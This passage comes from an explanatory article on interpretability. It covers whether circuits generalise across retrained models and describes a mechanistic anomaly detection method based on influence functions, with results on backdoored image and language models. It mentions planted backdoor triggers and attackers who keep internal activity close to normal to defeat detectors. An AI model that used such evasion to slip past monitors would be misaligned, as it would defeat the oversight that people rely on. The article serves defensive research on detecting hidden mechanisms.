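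The evidence from a second task is weaker. Li and colleagues studied 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions, using training sentences on which a grammatical rule and a word-order rule gave the same answer. Of the 59 models with an attention head that picked out the main verb's auxiliary, 76% followed the grammatical rule on new sentences. But judging from the reported figures, about 67% of all the models did so, so using the head to predict a model's rule is only a modest improvement on always guessing "grammatical".

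The presence of these heads may predict that a network follows a rule even if the heads don't implement it. Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in the bracket networks by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but had large effects on the new strings. Networks with one type of head became less likely to follow the nesting rule, as expected. Networks with another type became more likely to follow it, so the attention patterns of those heads had made them less likely to follow the rule, even though those heads were also more common in nesting networks.

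The effects of this intervention on familiar and new strings had a correlation of only 0.24. So even if disabling part of a policy changes nothing in ordinary decisions, that part may still matter in unusual ones. Circuits that researchers find and test only on familiar inputs have the same limitation.

A result for one policy also does not automatically extend to a retrained copy. With the same training settings, changing the random starting weights or the order of the data could move a network's accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at one point in training, so nobody knows whether the circuit exists in other versions. An operator who updates the robot's policy has to repeat the checks, even if the new version scores just as well on the usual tests.

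### Watching for unusual mechanisms

No test before deployment can include every condition that will arise later, so some researchers want to monitor policies in use. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag an output, even one that looks normal, if it seems to come from a different internal process than the outputs on a set of trusted inputs. This doesn't require an explanation of either process.

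Researchers mostly test detectors on backdoors, which are hidden rules that someone plants during training. For example, a small checkerboard patch might make an image classifier label any picture "aeroplane". Many detectors measure how far a network's internal activity is from its activity on trusted inputs. An attacker who knows this can design inputs that trigger the hidden rule while keeping the activity close to normal.

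Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid measuring internal activity. Their method builds on influence functions, which estimate how strongly a model's behaviour on one example is tied to its behaviour on another through the weights they share. It works as follows:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the model, favouring changes that keep its performance on the trusted inputs good.
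2. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted input. The loss is a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer.
3. Record the loss on the new input too, using the original model's own answer as the right one, since nobody knows the true answer.
4. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input and the trusted inputs rise and fall together across the copies.

If $w$ stands for the weights of an altered copy, $\hat y$ for the original model's answer and $T$ for the set of trusted inputs, the usual score is

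$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\mathrm{Corr}_w\bigl[\ell(z;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\bigr].$$

A low score means the model depends on different weights for the new input than for the trusted inputs. For images, the method averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, because a normal picture of an aeroplane should correlate with trusted pictures of aeroplanes, but not necessarily with those of cats.

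On image backdoors, the method had an average defence effectiveness rating of 0.93 across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. This rating rises when a defence stops an attack and falls when it reduces accuracy on clean inputs. On language models with backdoors, its AUROC was at least 0.98, even when attackers had disguised the internal activity well enough to defeat other detectors.

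A planted backdoor is probably easier to detect than an exception that arises naturally. In 2025, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested a wide range of other detectors on "quirky" language models, which had learned to make systematic errors in certain contexts. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

As in the search for reversals, false alarms can outnumber true detections when anomalies are rare, even with an AUROC of 0.98. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow two bell curves of the same width. A threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs would then catch about 90% of the anomalies. If 10 of 10,000 decisions are anomalous, the detector will catch about nine and raise about 500 false alarms.

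### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

A detector of unusual mechanisms shouldn't flag an input merely because it is rare. The toy robot, for example, might apply its ordinary rule to the longest gap it has ever seen. In practice, unusual mechanisms are hard to separate from unusual inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report early evidence that their method also detects images of kinds absent from training and images subtly altered to fool the classifier. These images and the backdoored ones form separate clusters in a map of how the losses correlate, which could help an analyst sort the alarms. The score alone doesn't identify the kind of anomaly.

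A decision can also be an exception to an explanation without having an unusual mechanism. Suppose the trusted set contains only decisions with a marker of +1, and the robot's network calculates its score as $wgc$, with a single weight $w = 2$. Raising $w$ slightly makes the robot more confident in every decision, including the reversals. The losses therefore all move together, and the detector won't flag any of the reversals.

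Suppose another network has two weights, both equal to 2, and calculates the score as $w_1g$ when the marker is +1 and $-w_2g$ when it is −1. The second robot makes the same decisions as the first. But the trusted decisions depend only on $w_1$ and the reversals only on $w_2$, so small changes to the two weights are unrelated and the detector flags the reversals.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues' theory predicts this difference. They argue that a hidden mechanism must rely mainly on weights that can change without affecting normal behaviour, because otherwise it would disturb that behaviour and become detectable. This is plausible for a backdoor designed to stay hidden, but a reversal that the policy learned in ordinary training may share all its weights with the decisions around it.

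The choice of trusted inputs matters just as much. If they include decisions made with a sticker on the camera lens, the detector will treat the robot's response to the sticker as normal. If they include no sirens, the detector may flag a sensible response to an ambulance. The analyst can therefore use alarms to choose which decisions to examine, but needs the direct queries described earlier to find out whether the explanation fails there. The first robot's reversals never raise an alarm, so the analyst would also have to keep testing a random sample of its decisions.
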